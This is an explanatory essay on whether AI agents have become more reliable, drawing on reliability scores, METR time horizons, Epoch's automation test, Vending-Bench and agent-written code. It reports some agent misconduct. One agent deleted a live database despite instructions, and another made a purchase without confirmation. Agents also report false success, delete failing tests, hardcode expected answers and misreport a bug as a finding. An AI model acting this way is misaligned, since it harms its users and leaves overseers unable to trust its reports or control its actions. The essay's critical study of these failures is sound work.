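One study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 GAIA tasks, which require web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The study excluded the other 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks because they contained errors. Each agent did every task five times under normal conditions. It also did the tasks with five rewordings of the instructions, with altered data formats,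 and with tools that failed at random with a probability of 20%.

The overall reliability score is the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. Over the two years, it improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more.

That result is easy to misread, because the score deliberately leaves out how often an agent succeeds. If an agent solves a task in a share p of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is

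(2p − 1)²

An agent that solves the task in four runs out of five scores 0.36, the same as an agent that solves it in one run out of five. A model's success rate could therefore rise from 20% to 80% on every task without raising its consistency score, and a model that always fails gets a perfect score. This may partly explain why small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs differ more.

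The robustness score has a similar limit. It compares an agent's accuracy under difficult conditions with its accuracy under normal ones. Most models were already close to the maximum for tool failures and format changes, which limited how much the overall score could rise.

The small gain in reliability therefore means that new agents' remaining failures are still hard to anticipate, even though they fail less often than old agents. On GAIA, some of the newest models were worse than older ones at signaling through their confidence which of their answers were right. If an agent's confidence were a good guide to its success, a person could check only the low-confidence results. Otherwise, the person has to check everything or accept some unnoticed failures.

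Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. The order matters only in some tasks. In one MettleBench task, for example, removing leaked passwords before recovering lost work permanently destroyed that work.

Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of the overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. To calculate their safety score, they multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a severe one has a severity of 1. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of its tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4%. The most common violation in the airline tasks was charging or refunding the wrong amount. In real use, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite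 being instructed not to, and OpenAI's Operator bought something without asking the user to confirm.

The study used one harness per benchmark and included only 26 customer-service tasks. It also predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so it can't show whether the newest models are more consistent.

### Fewer mistakes or better repairs

METR's paper of March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributed the growth in time horizons largely to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Horizons, like success rates, cannot show how much each contributed. In the formula for compounding errors, the length of task an agent can handle is roughly proportional to

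1 / (e(1 − dr))

where e is the error rate per step and dr is the share of mistakes that the agent notices and repairs. Suppose an agent starts with an error rate of 1% and repairs nothing. To handle tasks 27 times as long, it could lower its error rate to 0.037%. It could instead keep making mistakes at the same rate and repair 96% of them. It could also do some of each, for instance by making a fifth as many mistakes and repairing 81% of those.

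In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, most models, including older ones, kept nearly all of their accuracy when tools failed at random. Better handling of such faults therefore cannot explain much of the rise in accuracy on those two benchmarks. But agents can often get past a random fault by trying again, and ToolMaze showed that permanent and silent faults are much harder to handle.

Researchers could test this directly by giving several generations of models the same tasks and labelling every mistake and repair. Rahman and colleagues labelled runs this way, but mostly for models of about the same age. Repeating their work with Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would show whether e has fallen, dr has risen, or both.

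### Work that a program cannot score

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, which is one reason models have improved so much at coding and mathematics. METR's November update included some tasks that need judgement instead. Models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

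Models are also improving at designing tests. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. However, none of the designs was found to be useful, which is hard to reconcile with that rating unless the bar was lower than usefulness. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

METR's tests of individual models show a similar contrast. METR (June 2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. But it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR (November 2026) judged Mythos 5.2, the successor to Mythos 5, a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but still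 thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic, which makes both Mythos models, could review and edit the November summary before METR approved the final text.

Choosing the wrong measure of success is a silent error, and the agent may not discover it until someone questions the choice.

### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tested whether agents could do its employees' jobs. The tasks included designing graphics, analysing data and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, October 2026). The test covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Hong and colleagues graded the results against the standards they apply to a human employee. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

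The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised each of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. They also warn that the requirements the models met may have been the easier ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments.

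GPT-6 Astra failed to recover from one of its mistakes because it misdiagnosed the cause. In a pilot experiment testing other AI models, it set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. GPT-6 Astra noticed the missing answers but reported them as an important finding about the models' abilities, so it had no reason to fix the limit.

Claude Fable 5.1 failed differently at a design task. It had many examples of Epoch's style to work from, but it produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. A chart can end up cluttered even if no single step in making it is wrong, so checking each step might not have helped.

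In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on a test of six models, including these newer ones. Again, none met the standard for an employee.

Epoch's choice of tasks makes that result more likely. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch removes every task that a model masters, the test will always be left with tasks that models fail. The progress is still real, since an attempt in February to automate one Epoch researcher's work failed on every task.

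### Tasks inside AI companies

OpenAI has also found that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that time horizons greatly overstate what agents can do. At an 80% success rate, horizons based on METR's data were 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as at Google. Naam's figures imply real-work horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

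Naam estimated the METR-style horizons in these ratios by converting the models' scores on a general index of AI capabilities, so an error in the conversion would affect every ratio.

Impossible tasks could also account for some of the gap, an objection that Naam addresses in his post. Real requests sometimes lack information or ask for something nobody could deliver, and the 80% horizon is very sensitive to how common such requests are. If 10% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a constant risk of failure, that would cut its measured horizon roughly in half. If 19% were impossible, it would have to complete 98.8% of the others, and its horizon would be 18 times shorter. At 20% or more, its horizon would effectively be zero.

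Even so, Naam's result points in the same direction as Epoch's and METR's. METR has found that agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when a program does the scoring.

### Running a business for a simulated year

Some tests have an agent manage a business for a long time, with no single correct answer. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the agent ran a simulated vending machine. It had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a small daily fee. Each step was easy, but a full run took more than 20 million tokens.

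Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most of their runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot what they had ordered, or got caught up in irrelevant problems from which they seldom recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that its business had closed, and when the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the model's context filled up, so a lack of memory probably did not cause them. An early false belief that the agent never rechecked fits the examples better.

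Later models did much better. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had turned a starting balance of $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year in the second version of the benchmark. But a business can make many small mistakes and still profit, so a high balance is weak evidence that an agent recovers well from errors.

Agents do worse in workplaces with strict rules. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test in which 18 models each worked through 56 simulated nine-hour workdays. Their responsibilities changed during the day, and they had to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the other 16 models completed fewer than 20%.

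At Claude Fable 5.2's rate, an agent would complete a five-day week without a failed day only 16% of the time, if the days were independent and equally hard. But some days are harder than others, so it would probably have more weeks with no failures than that, and also more weeks with several. Because the gap between the best models and the rest is wide, results from a weaker or older model are weak evidence of what the best ones can do.

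### Do unattended runs fail silently?

Many programmers say their agents work for hours or days without help and produce complex software. Jason Gorman, a software trainer, thinks most of these runs have failed without anyone noticing. He calls this "silent failing" in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?* (2026). The agent makes a mistake, reports success and builds on the mistake, and the person who receives the result doesn't test it well enough to find out.

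Gorman recommends mutation testing as a check. A program makes small deliberate changes to the code, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, and reruns the tests. If the tests still pass, they would have missed a real bug of that kind. In the web shop, someone could deliberately break the handling of German prices. If every test still passed, the tests would be no evidence that German prices were right. Gorman reports that mutation testing usually shows a high chance that agent-written code is broken without its owners knowing. He also notes that agents sometimes delete failing tests or write code that returns the expected answer without doing the work.

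Zeng and colleagues' findings on false reports of success support much of this. Gorman goes further, seeing no confirmed case of an agent working reliably for long periods unattended and a growing number of reasons to think that this kind of technology never will.

Gorman's examples are weaker than his general point. He mentions a web browser and a C compiler that agents built in experiments by the makers of Cursor and Claude Code, and says neither worked, but he gives no test results. According to Anthropic, the compiler had significant gaps but could build the Linux kernel, so it could be unfit for general use and still do a great deal correctly.

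METR's results are a better answer to Gorman because METR runs each task six times and scores the finished work, rather than relying on the agent's report. AI models and keyword searches flag runs in which the agent may have cheated, and several people then review the flagged runs and correct the scores. A run that still counts as a success after this process is unlikely to be a silent failure. But an agent fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, so METR's results show that long unattended runs can succeed, not that they do so reliably.

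METR found that agents' 50% and 80% time horizons, the lengths of task they complete at those success rates, have grown at similar rates. It expects horizons at higher success rates to follow. If they do, agents will fail less often on tasks of a given length than they do today. The trend is weaker evidence about work that can't be scored automatically, where Epoch and METR found the largest weaknesses.

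The port of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, is one of the largest successes so far. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, described how Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

A port gives an agent unusually good feedback. The old program shows what the new one should do, so any difference in behaviour is a likely mistake, and tests written for the old program can help find it. Rust's compiler also rejects programs with certain kinds of memory error, so some mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed show up as compiler errors. An agent that designs a new product has no old version to compare it with. An engineer also supervised the port, so it does not settle Gorman's argument about agents that work alone.

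An agent needs to be more reliable when it acts without supervision. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work before it takes effect. The same agent would be unacceptable if it issued refunds on its own.

Supervised agents seem to save time. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers in early 2025 but that newer models appear to speed them up considerably. METR could no longer measure the effect well, partly because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up. Others now run several agents at once, which makes it hard to tell how long each task took.
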